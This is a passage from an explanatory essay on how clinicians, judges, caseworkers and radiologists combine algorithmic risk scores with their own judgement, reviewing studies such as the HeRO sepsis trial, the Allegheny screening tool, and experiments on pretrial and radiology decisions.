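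The score expressed a baby's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours as a multiple of the average risk. It updated every hour and appeared next to a graph of the past five days. The researchers told staff that a rising score should lead them to examine the baby and consider blood tests. They did not define a worrying rise or require any action, so clinicians could decide how much to rely on the score, if at all.

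Of the infants whose scores were visible, 8.1 per cent died, against 10.2 per cent of the others, or one death fewer for every 48 infants monitored. This is encouraging, but mortality was a secondary outcome, and the difference only just met the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.04). The main outcome, the number of days alive and off a ventilator in the 120 days after enrolment, averaged 95.9 with the score displayed and 93.6 without, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (P = 0.08).

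These results are evidence that showing staff a score can help even when nobody tells them exactly how to respond. They cannot show whether staff were wise to discount some scores. Moorman and colleagues compared letting staff interpret the score themselves with showing them no score. They did not test a rule that every rise must lead to a blood test, or record which scores staff believed. Perhaps experienced nurses spared many babies needless treatment by ignoring familiar spikes. Or perhaps they ignored some spikes that mattered, and a stricter rule would have saved more lives. To distinguish these possibilities, the study would have needed a third group of infants for whom a high score triggered a fixed response.

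The researchers also did not study how the display reduced deaths. Earlier treatment is a reasonable guess. Among infants with proven sepsis, 10.0 per cent of those with visible scores died within 30 days of the first episode, against 16.1 per cent of the others. But staff knew which babies had a visible score, and may simply have gone to the bedside more often because they saw a number on a screen.

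The developers had a financial interest in the result. The manufacturer, Medical Predictive Science Corporation, helped fund the trial and supplied the equipment, and Moorman and another author held shares in the company. The paper states that the funders had no role in the design or analysis, and an independent statistician reported to the board that monitored the trial. The financial interest doesn't make the finding wrong, but it makes replication by other people more valuable.

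### Later evidence and doubts

The closest thing to a replication comes from a Rotterdam hospital that introduced HeRO in 2018. Its guideline makes the nurse's habit a rule: staff consider blood tests for inflammation when a baby's score has risen more than 2 points above that baby's own baseline. *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022) compared 515 very premature infants admitted before the change with 620 admitted after it. Deaths within ten days of a suspected episode of sepsis fell from 10.3 to 7.6 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the change, babies with sepsis were less severely ill, and staff took more blood for inflammation tests but did not use more antibiotics.

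There was no simultaneous comparison group, so other improvements in care could account for some of this. The hospital also began using a new drug for suspected sepsis in the last six months, although leaving out those months made little difference to the mortality estimate. A rule based on a baby's own baseline has the same weakness as the nurse's judgement, because if the score has already been high for days, the baseline is high too.

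Most high HeRO scores are false alarms. Kurul and colleagues cite a study of 2,384 infants in which more than 90 per cent of raised scores had nothing to do with sepsis. Even a well-calibrated score can produce this many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. In the trial, an infant's average risk of proven sepsis in the next 24 hours was 0.62 per cent, so a score of 3 (three times the average) means a risk of about 1.9 per cent. Staff should therefore expect most scores of 3 not to be followed by sepsis.

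Moorman (2022), in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, responds to the worry about false alarms by pointing out that a low score can also be reassuring. He supposes that low scores prevented about as many investigations for sepsis as high scores started, since the trial found no significant increase in blood cultures or antibiotics. His reading is a little too favourable, because the trial's report gives 10 per cent more blood cultures in the group with visible scores, a difference on the border of significance.

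It is also uncertain how well a trial that ended in 2010 applies to babies today. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival*, King, Carlo and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that infection rates and ventilator use have changed since then. They still consider the monitor good value and read the Rotterdam results as some evidence that the benefit carries over, though King works for the manufacturer.

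Staff may need to adjust for gestational age as well as a baby's usual trend. According to the review *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis*, gestational age strongly affects how often babies with high HeRO scores develop sepsis and how often those with low scores do not. Two babies with the same score and the same steady trend can therefore have different risks if one was born several weeks earlier in pregnancy.

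### How one unit learned to discount the score

In *Diffusing an Innovation* (2019), Kitzmiller and colleagues used interviews with 22 doctors and nurses at the University of Virginia, the first hospital to join the HeRO trial, to find out how staff had come to use the score. At first, staff mostly ignored it. They had received a short presentation on what the number meant, but nobody could say what to do about it because nobody had used it before. Each group of six to nine beds had one central screen, and some people had to stand on "tippy toes" to read it.

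The unit then asked nurses to write down the score every four hours and to alert a doctor or nurse practitioner if it reached 2 or rose by 2. Doctors in specialist training had to report the trend on morning rounds. A nurse practitioner called the written record "a turning point".

At first, staff who paid attention to the score overreacted to it. Another nurse practitioner recalled that in the early days a score above 2 led to a full sepsis investigation, and said, "I felt like there was a lot of unnecessary workups." With experience, staff learned that many babies with rising scores never developed sepsis, and they became more selective about when to test. Junior doctors learned to do the same by listening to senior doctors reason aloud about particular babies. By the time of the interviews, staff treated the score as one "piece of the puzzle".

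These interviews add a step that is easy to miss in Maiers's account: someone must record enough 3s to make the score familiar before a nurse can discount it. They also suggest that the trial did not test only what happens when staff interpret scores freely. If the charting and reporting rules were in force during the trial, as the interviews imply, staff at this hospital could decide what a high score meant but were not allowed to overlook it, and this requirement may account for some of the benefit.

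The evidence is limited because staff were recalling events from years before, in the hospital where the monitor was invented, and Moorman helped to design the interview study. As in Maiers's research, nobody checked whether the judgement staff had acquired was accurate. Staff would say they had learned not to overreact whether they had stopped reacting to false alarms or had grown complacent.

### When the score itself is wrong

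Scores are sometimes miscalculated, which lets researchers check whether people rely less on wrong scores than on correct ones. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

From August 2016 these workers saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the people involved in each call. One model predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home and another whether somebody will call about the child again. The screen shows the higher of the two scores, or the highest score for any child if the call involves more than one. When the placement score is 18 or more, the screen also labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

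The county later discovered that a fault had caused some database queries to return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Some were far off, but most were the same or close, which may be why a later version of the paper (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) uses the word "misestimated" instead of "erroneous".

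Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did even better when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent in the second. When a case should have been labelled mandatory, workers were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was. They did not correct as clearly for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

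The workers may not have spotted the errors. They could hear the caller's account and open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. A worker who relied on those records and gave the score little weight would reach a decision closer to the correct score than to the displayed one, without suspecting a fault. The figures on services are reassuring, but the social workers who decided on services may have relied on the same family history.

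The score seems to have influenced workers without replacing the records. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but among cases that met the correct standard for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Their continued use of the records protected families from the fault, whether or not anyone noticed it.

Later research on child-welfare workers suggests how this could happen. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study in which Allegheny's call screeners had been told little about how the tool worked, found its behaviour unpredictable and thought it unreliable. Such general distrust would reduce the harm from wrong scores, but it would also lose some of the benefit of correct ones. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated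 Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's workers did the same, a score of 13 that should have been 19 would have done little harm, because they were not relying on the 13.

A worker can also believe a score and still decide against it. *Better Together?* (2025), which describes a similar tool that cannot use the text of the allegation, gives the example of a child with a long child-welfare history and a high score. If the new allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect under state law, the worker should not open an investigation, even if the score is accurate about the child's future. How often people depart from a score is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

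De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the Allegheny result partly to the workers' access to the original records and partly to their experience of doing the job before the tool existed. That experience will disappear as new workers replace them. The tool showed only a score. Had it also listed the facts behind the score, a worker might have noticed that it counted zero earlier investigations instead of three. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which were correct.

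## How seeing a score changes the meaning of other evidence

When readers believe a score, it can change how they interpret other evidence, such as a baby's temperature or a defendant's missed hearing. Maiers illustrates this step, accumulative reading, with a baby who at first seemed to have trouble with his milk.

### From a feeding problem to an infection

Near the end of a shift, a clinician whom Maiers calls Anthony noticed that most of a baby's last feed was still in his stomach and looked bloody, and that the stomach was rounder and firmer than three hours earlier. Anthony told a colleague he was concerned, but he did not know the cause. He later said signs like these could be "just a feeding thing". Soon after he left, the baby's Horizon score jumped and the baby's temperature began to rise. The night staff did a full sepsis investigation, and the baby did have an infection.

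The undigested milk and the firm stomach were not new, but alongside a high score they looked like signs of infection. It is hard to tell how much the score contributed, because the temperature rose at about the same time and would have worried the staff anyway. Anthony had also gone home by then and only heard the next morning what had happened.

An invented example shows why this change of interpretation can be reasonable. Suppose 100 babies have these stomach signs, and 10 of them have an infection while 90 have a feeding problem. The score jumps in 6 of the 10 and in 9 of the 90. If a baby's score jumps, the chance of infection is 6 in 15, or 40 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is 4 in 85, or about 5 per cent. A firm stomach is therefore alarming if the score has jumped and probably harmless if it hasn't.

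Horizon's developers intended it as an early warning, but staff rarely told Maiers about a case in which a rising score was the first and main sign of infection. They usually noticed the score after other symptoms or at the same time, and it then strengthened or weakened a suspicion they already had. Used this way, the score does little for babies nobody is worried about, the ones an early warning is supposed to help. It can also wrongly reassure staff. In the invented example, a team that investigated only after a jump in the score would miss 4 of the 10 infections, all in babies it had already suspected.

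Maiers's interviews may understate how often the score came first. If staff treated a baby early because of a score, the baby might never look very ill, and staff might then have little to say about the case.

### Three things that can happen in the reader's mind

Suppose a judge sees a high score for a defendant who missed a hearing last year. The judge may take the missed hearing as evasion, though without the score it might have looked like forgetfulness. Or the judge may go back through the file to find out why the score is high, notice a violent charge, and stop looking. The judge may also keep the same view of the defendant but give more weight to avoiding a new arrest, relative to the defendant's liberty and job.

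Reinterpreting a fact or searching for an explanation changes how risky the defendant seems to the judge. A judge who gives risk more weight may order detention even if the defendant seems no riskier than before. An observer in court would see only that the judge read a high score and ordered detention, so separating these effects requires an experiment.

### Facts that make a high score easier to accept

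Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated their chances of missing court or being arrested before trial. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a score from a tool the researchers had built, which was about as accurate as the tools used in American courts. Participants earned more for better estimates.

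For each defendant, the researchers measured how far the score had moved people:

influence = (t − c)/(r − c),

where r is the score, c is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and t is the average estimate of people who did. If the score is 40 per cent and the averages are 30 without it and 36 with it, the influence is 0.6. The average across defendants was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

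The weight participants gave the score depended on what else was in the defendant's profile. When the score was higher than they would have guessed, they moved further towards it if the defendant faced a violent charge, had more previous convictions or was Black. When it was lower than they would have guessed, they moved less if the defendant had missed court before. The tool had already used the charge, the convictions and the missed hearings, so participants may have counted those facts twice.

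We would expect this pattern if people look in the file for something that explains a high score and accept the score more readily when they find it. But Green and Chen had only the estimates and participants' survey answers. They did not track what participants looked at, or in what order, so we can only infer that participants searched the file this way.

The racial difference is worrying but small in absolute terms. The influence of a higher score was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, although the tool was about equally well calibrated for both groups. The average increase was 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. That gap was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant (P = 0.076), but it was when they analysed every estimate separately (P = 0.003).

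### What eight judges did with an explanation

If readers look for facts that explain a score, a court could supply those facts. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested one way of supplying them with eight sitting state judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment and had been on the bench for an average of 16 years. In video interviews of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding invented cases based on real ones from Iowa.

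For each case, a judge first made a decision after seeing the charge, the defendant's record, the scores and the recommendation. The researchers then showed the judge single changes to the record that would have altered the recommendation. For example, one fewer missed hearing might have made it less restrictive, and one more pending charge might have made it stricter. The researchers intended these "counterfactual explanations" to show how much the recommendation depended on each fact. A judge who saw that it depended heavily on one old missed hearing could ask what had happened that day.

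At first, the judges thought the changes were real. One said, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear," about a defendant who had two. Others wanted to know what the new pending charge was, or could not understand how the same defendant had become both less and more risky. In a real court, a judge who made this mistake could jail someone because of a conviction that never happened.

Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them. Their job was to decide about the actual defendant, and nothing about him had changed. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a presentation on what the explanations meant and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of the remaining four judges could then say correctly what the explanations meant, but they didn't use them either.

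Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not what would follow if the defendant had a different past. The judges were right that the explanations contained nothing new about the defendant, but they did contain new information about the tool, and only one judge saw a use for it. This judge said that if one fact moved the recommendation several steps, "it would give me some pause about the underlying math".

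The order of events may have contributed to the result, because each judge had announced a decision before seeing the explanation, and people don't like to reverse themselves in front of an interviewer. The cases were also invented, and eight judges are too few to show how judges in general would respond.

One judge described in an interview how a score could prompt a search of the file. The judge was comfortable accepting the recommendation at the extremes of the scale, but with a 3, 4 or 5 would start "going back and looking at the individual risk factors". This is a sensible way to save time if the extreme scores are reliable, but the judge would be less likely to find a clerical error that produced a 6 than one that produced a 4.

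### When risk counts for more

To find out whether seeing a score makes people give more weight to risk, a researcher needs to know how risky each defendant seemed to the person deciding. But asking that person would spoil the experiment by drawing their attention to risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, therefore had some people estimate risk and others make the decisions.

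The researchers recruited 2,140 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 1,040 to pretrial cases and 1,100 to applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, about three-quarters made 30 yes-or-no decisions, to release or detain a defendant or to approve or reject a loan. The others estimated the risk for 40 people. Some participants in each group saw a score and some did not. The researchers used the average estimate for a defendant as the risk that the deciders perceived, matching deciders who had seen the score with estimators who had also seen it.

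In the pretrial cases, the fitted relationship between perceived risk and detention was

without the score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r,

where r is perceived risk in tens of percentage points. Ten more points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The two lines cross at a perceived risk of about 42 per cent. Below that, participants who saw the score were less likely to detain, and above it they were more likely to. At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the score lowered the detention rate by 6.3 percentage points, and at 60 per cent it raised it by 8.7.

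Detention fell overall from 44.5 to 42.1 per cent, but Black defendants benefited less because their perceived risk was higher on average. In the study's simulations, the gap between Black and white detention rates was 5.6 percentage points if the score changed only the estimates of risk, and 7.5 points if it also changed the weight given to risk.

The loan results look more striking. The score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the rejection rate was 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it. In the simulations, the change in estimates alone would have lowered the rejection rate from 22 to 15 per cent. When participants perceived a 30 per cent risk, they rejected 8.7 per cent of applicants if they had not seen the score and 18.8 per cent if they had.

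A simpler explanation for some of this may be that the people making estimates earned a bonus for accuracy, while the people making decisions did not. If the deciders paid less attention to the score, applicants would have seemed riskier to them than the estimates suggest, and they would have appeared more cautious than they were. This is probably only part of the explanation, because it would not account for why their decisions matched the actual defaults slightly less often with the score than without it. Still, the experiment relies on one group's estimates to represent what another group thought.

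Participants do not seem to have noticed any change in how they made decisions. Those who saw the score made decisions that followed perceived risk more closely, but they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see it.

The score also changed which facts people used in their estimates. In the pretrial cases, they began to take age into account and treated violent charges and missed hearings as weaker signs of danger. This can be consistent with the earlier experiment, in which a violent charge made people readier to accept a high score. People may overrate violent charges when they have no score, and seeing a score corrects this on average, but they still accept an upward correction more easily when the charge is violent.

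It is uncertain how much of this applies to judges. Mechanical Turk workers have no legal standard to apply, no colleagues to answer to and no defendant in front of them. Judges already think about risk every day, so a score might do less to draw their attention to it. But Green and Chen cite research in which judges were susceptible to many of the same framing effects as other people. They also describe an experiment with 340 judges in which a risk assessment made a prison or jail sentence more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a well-off one. That result can't show whether the judges gave risk more weight or only revised their estimates of it, so the only direct evidence of a change in weight comes from laypeople.

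### A test with professional readers

A study of university admissions provides better evidence about experienced staff, though it does not concern risk scores. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues worked with a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. Reviewers saw each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, based on how likely the university would have been to admit a similar applicant in the past. They used the score as a rough guide to where to focus, and read the essays and recommendation letters themselves.

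The researchers built two models with the same method, training one on one year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, reviewers saw one model's score, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

This is useful because the review was otherwise the same, and the files and reviewers were alike on average in the two groups. Ordinarily, applicants with high scores also have stronger files, so their higher admission rate doesn't show that the score influenced the reviewers. The design was also fair to applicants, because neither score was known to be worse.

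The displayed score had no detectable effect on decisions. Where the models disagreed, applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when the higher score was shown, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.21). Larger disagreements between the models did not consistently increase the effect, and showing the higher score did not benefit applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

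The data rule out an increase of more than about one percentage point in the admission rate. But even one point could matter, because the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants when reviewers saw the lower score. One more point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Reviewers may have given the score little weight, or they may have generally relied on it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. Lee and colleagues also note that a court or hospital might get a different result if it tied the score more closely to the decision or had less experienced readers.

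The experiment does not contradict the finding that a score can give risk more weight. Every reviewer saw a score, so if seeing one changed what they cared about, it would have done so in both groups. Testing this would require some applications with no score. The experiment does suggest that experienced readers with a detailed file do not necessarily reinterpret it to fit the score beside it, but a judge with a thin file and five minutes has much less to weigh against the score.

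### Whether to form a view before seeing the score

If seeing a score changes how people read the other evidence, one possible remedy is to have them read that evidence first. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with 1,156 people who estimated risk in pretrial cases and 732 who estimated it for loans. Some saw no score, some saw it beside the profile, and some made their own estimate before seeing the score and giving a final answer. Other groups started with the score already filled in as their answer, saw a list of facts that had raised or lowered it, or learned the outcome after each case.

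The table shows average accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" earns 0.75.

| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score beside the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both settings, people did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score, but only slightly better than when they were simply shown it. Filling in the score in advance worked about as well as showing it beside the profile. Listing the facts behind the score also worked about as well, which is another reason to doubt that explanations help much.

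The estimate-first group may not have benefited from the order itself. People in that group made better first estimates than people who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases. In the pretrial setting, those first estimates were already about as accurate (0.772) as the answers of people who could see the score. They also had to consider each case twice, which may have made them more careful.

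Racial differences were also smallest among participants who made their own estimate before seeing the score. Compared with the score, participants' answers were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones when the score appeared beside the profile, but only 0.6 points higher when participants made their own estimate first. The racial difference in how far a higher score moved people was also smaller in the estimate-first group, at 0.07 compared with 0.38. That comparison is less reliable, because Green and Chen measured movement from each person's own first estimate in the estimate-first group and from other people's average in the other.

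People who read the file first did not learn when to trust the tool. In both settings, participants in the estimate-first group who rated the tool as more accurate tended to be those who had seen it perform worse. The earlier experiment with 554 people also showed no sign that order matters much. Of the 156 who described their method, 79 said they started from the score and 58 said they judged first, and both groups averaged 0.79. This is weak evidence, however, because participants chose their own methods.

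None of these experiments tested whether judging a case before seeing the score keeps risk from gaining weight in the decision. It could even have the opposite effect, because writing down a probability of rearrest first makes a judge think about risk. Green and Chen avoided this problem by separating estimates from decisions. A court might do better to ask for a provisional decision with reasons, including the reasons for release, but nobody in these studies tried that.

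When a decision is based on a file, there is a modest case for reading the file before seeing the score. This takes a few minutes, and a judge who writes down a first view can later see what the score changed. Judges who receive the report as the case is called have little time for this. A first view can also become hard to revise, as may have happened in the interviews with the eight judges.

Looking at the score only after forming a suspicion makes less sense with a bedside monitor, because the score would no longer give nurses an early warning. A high score should prompt someone to feel the baby's stomach, as long as they would still notice if it was soft.

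## Weighing the score and other evidence without counting anything twice

A nurse who has seen a high score and then felt a firm stomach has two pieces of evidence and needs one estimate of the risk. The odds calculation from the neonatal unit works here too, with the score as the starting point:

updated odds = score's odds × likelihood ratio of the new sign among people with the same score.

The condition at the end is easy to overlook. People usually learn a different ratio from experience and textbooks, one that compares everyone who will have the event with everyone who won't. That ratio is usually too large if the score already reflects the sign.

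### A fever that is already in the score

Suppose a hospital score gives a patient a 20 per cent risk of deteriorating within a day, or odds of 1 to 4. The patient has a fever, and across the whole ward, fever is four times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who do not. A doctor who multiplies the odds by 4 gets 4 to 4, a risk of 50 per cent.

But the score already includes temperature, so the doctor has counted the fever twice. Perhaps the patient's other measurements would have given odds of 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent, and the fever raised this to 20 per cent. Patients who score 20 per cent without a fever have something else wrong with them, such as very low blood pressure. If the score weights temperature correctly, they are in as much danger as this patient, and the right estimate for this patient is still 20 per cent.

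The table shows three possibilities for 100 patients who all score 20 per cent, of whom 20 will deteriorate.

| Sign | Present among the 20 who deteriorate | Present among the 80 who do not | Likelihood ratio | Risk with the sign | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, fully counted in the score | 15 | 60 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Fever, partly counted in the score | 15 | 40 | 1.5 | 27% | 11% |
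| A sign the score does not reflect | 12 | 12 | 4 | 50% | 11% |

A fever might add a little information beyond the score, as in the second row, if the formula gives 38.5 and 41 degrees the same points. A sign doesn't belong in the third row just because the formula leaves it out. Clammy skin may not be an input, but if it appears mostly in patients with low blood pressure, the score already reflects most of what it means. Its ratio among patients with the same score would then be close to 1.

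A reader who sees only a label can learn more from the fever than one who sees the exact score. Suppose the "high" category contains 100 patients with a 20 per cent risk and 100 with a 40 per cent risk, and 30 of the first group and 60 of the second have a fever. The average risk is 30 per cent across the category but 33 per cent among patients with a fever, because more of them come from the 40 per cent group. Someone who could see the exact score would already know which group a patient was in, so the fever would add nothing.

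### The two ratios on a real ward

Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, collected figures that let us compare the two ratios. They asked first-year doctors at an American teaching hospital how likely each of their patients was to need an emergency response or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. They compared the answers with the Rothman Index, a commercial score based on vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. The study covered 1,874 patient-days, and the patient deteriorated after 35 of them.

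The researchers sorted both the doctors' answers and the index into high, medium and low. The doctors' answers were high for 13 of the 35 deteriorations (37 per cent) and 209 of the other 1,839 patient-days (11 per cent), a ratio of about 3.3. Among the 235 patient-days when the index was high, they were high for 7 of 14 deteriorations (50 per cent) and 54 of the other 221 patient-days (24 per cent), a ratio of only about 2.

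A high index by itself meant a 6 per cent risk. Multiplying the corresponding odds by 3.3 gives a 17 per cent risk, but when the doctor's rating and the index were both "high", 7 of 61 patients deteriorated, or 11.5 per cent. With so few deteriorations, chance could explain the gap, but we would expect a lower risk than 17 per cent if the doctors' ratings and the index reflect some of the same signs.

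### When nobody knows the ratio

Staff seldom know the ratio among people with the same score. Finding it would require recording the extra sign for many such people and waiting for their outcomes, and a developer with those data could add the sign to the score. Manski (2016), in *Credible Ecological Inference for Personalized Medicine*, shows that a clinician can still narrow down a patient's risk with two figures that are easier to obtain: the risk at that score, p, and the share of people with that score who have the extra sign, q.

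The risk at the score is an average of the risk with the trait, r₁, and the risk without it, r₀:

p = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀.

Nobody knows r₀, but it must be between 0 and 1. Putting those two extremes into the equation gives the limits for r₁:

(p − (1 − q))/q ≤ r₁ ≤ p/q,

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and half the patients have the trait. Of 100 patients, 20 will deteriorate and 50 have the trait. If all 20 are among those 50, the risk with the trait is 40 per cent, and if none of them are, it is zero. The two known figures allow anything in between.

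That range is wide, but it excludes 50 per cent. If a trait raises the risk from 20 to 50 per cent, at most 40 per cent of the patients who score 20 per cent can have it, because otherwise the patients with the trait would have more deteriorations than the whole group. So a nurse who is worried about half of the patients with that score can't be right that each of them has an even chance of deteriorating.

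Modest assumptions narrow the range further. If clinicians assume that the trait does not lower the risk, the range becomes 20 to 40 per cent. If they also assume that patients without the trait have a risk of at least 10 per cent, it becomes 20 to 30. That is narrow enough for a team that would act at any risk above 15 per cent to decide, but not for a team with a cut-off of 25 per cent. Manski recommends assumptions of this kind because clinicians can state them openly and argue about them, which is difficult to do with a hunch.

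The method is least helpful for rare traits. Manski's example is a 40-year-old woman whose lifetime risk of invasive breast cancer is 9 per cent according to the National Cancer Institute's risk tool. The tool does not account for alcohol use, and a national survey classed 3.4 per cent of women as heavy drinkers. If the same share applies to women with her score, the risk for those who are not heavy drinkers must be between 5.8 and 9.3 per cent, but the risk for heavy drinkers could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If we assume that heavy drinking does not lower the risk, and that the others have a risk of at least 8 per cent, the range for heavy drinkers narrows to between 9 and 37 per cent.

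People are also most tempted to depart from a score when they know a rare and striking fact. Manski is responding to a 1989 review by the psychologists Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who gave the example of a patient whose broken leg could justify ignoring a formula's prediction. They concluded that clinicians find too many such exceptions and that predictions were more accurate overall when clinicians kept to the formula. Manski accepts that this may be true of informal judgement but argues that it does not rule out combining evidence and judgement more carefully. His bounds support part of the psychologists' warning, because when a trait is rare, nearly all the precision in the final estimate comes from the clinician's assumptions.

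### How radiologists combined a prediction with their own reading

Few clinicians work through such equations at the bedside. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts mentally combine a prediction with their own judgement. The study first circulated in 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026.

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In different parts of the experiment, they also saw an AI's probabilities for possible abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, both, or nothing else. The AI used only the X-ray. For each abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad categories: abnormal cloudiness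 in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists assessed different patients under each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

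The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own readings would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their answers moved 18 per cent closer to those probabilities, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they gave an abnormality a probability close to zero, but reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the range.

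Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. Their best-fitting model of the radiologists' answers is

log(updated odds) = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + 0.88 × log(odds from own reading).

Correct updating would give both terms a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should have quadrupled the odds multiplied them by only about 1.4. The researchers call this underweighting "automation neglect". The other error is in the likelihood ratio itself. The model fitted best when the ratio was calculated as if the AI's prediction were independent of what the radiologist had already seen. The researchers call this "signal dependence neglect".

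An invented case shows how the errors combine. Suppose 10 per cent of X-rays show a certain condition, the AI puts the probability for this one at 30 per cent, and the radiologist's own estimate is 60. The AI's figure is a reason for concern because it raises the odds almost fourfold from the base rate, from 1:9 to 3:7. If it were an independent second opinion, the radiologist should move from 60 to 85 per cent. But both estimates come from the same image and the AI's is lower, so the right answer may well be below 60. With the weights in the model, the radiologist would move to about 67 per cent, which is too small a rise if the AI's opinion is independent and a move in the wrong direction if it overlaps with the radiologist's.

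Giving the AI's prediction too little weight could not by itself have made the radiologists less accurate, because a person who adjusts an estimate in the right direction but not far enough still benefits from the prediction. Treating overlapping evidence as independent can reduce accuracy. The researchers estimated that this mistake would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. In those readings, the AI increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points.

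The radiologists made this error even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them its output for 50 example patients. Knowing a score's inputs is therefore not always enough to prevent the error. The radiologists still could not tell how much the AI's figure reflected the particular shadow on the X-ray that worried them.

If radiologists can't correct these errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases. For cloudiness in the lungs, the best policy in their calculations gave about half the cases to the AI alone when a missed diagnosis was very harmful. Radiologists decided the rest, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers calculated this policy directly from the accuracy of each arrangement, without relying on the equation. The recommendation might differ with another AI or with radiologists who had more practice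 using it.

The equation may summarize the radiologists' answers better than it describes how people think. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict, such as "More likely Over 21", and let them revise the estimate. Across 60,252 estimates, two other models of updating fitted better than a version of the equation that Agarwal and colleagues use. People revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident guess and hardly at all when it agreed with one.

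When the AI agrees with someone who is already fairly sure, that person may be close to correct in not becoming surer, because the AI's verdict comes from the same photograph. The participants were laypeople who saw a verdict without a probability, so their results are hard to compare with those from radiologists.

Radiologists may also change how they weigh an AI's findings with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They evidently came to give the AI more weight, but the rejection rate can't show whether they also learned to allow for the overlap between its findings and their own reading.

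### Adding nurses' and doctors' judgement to a score

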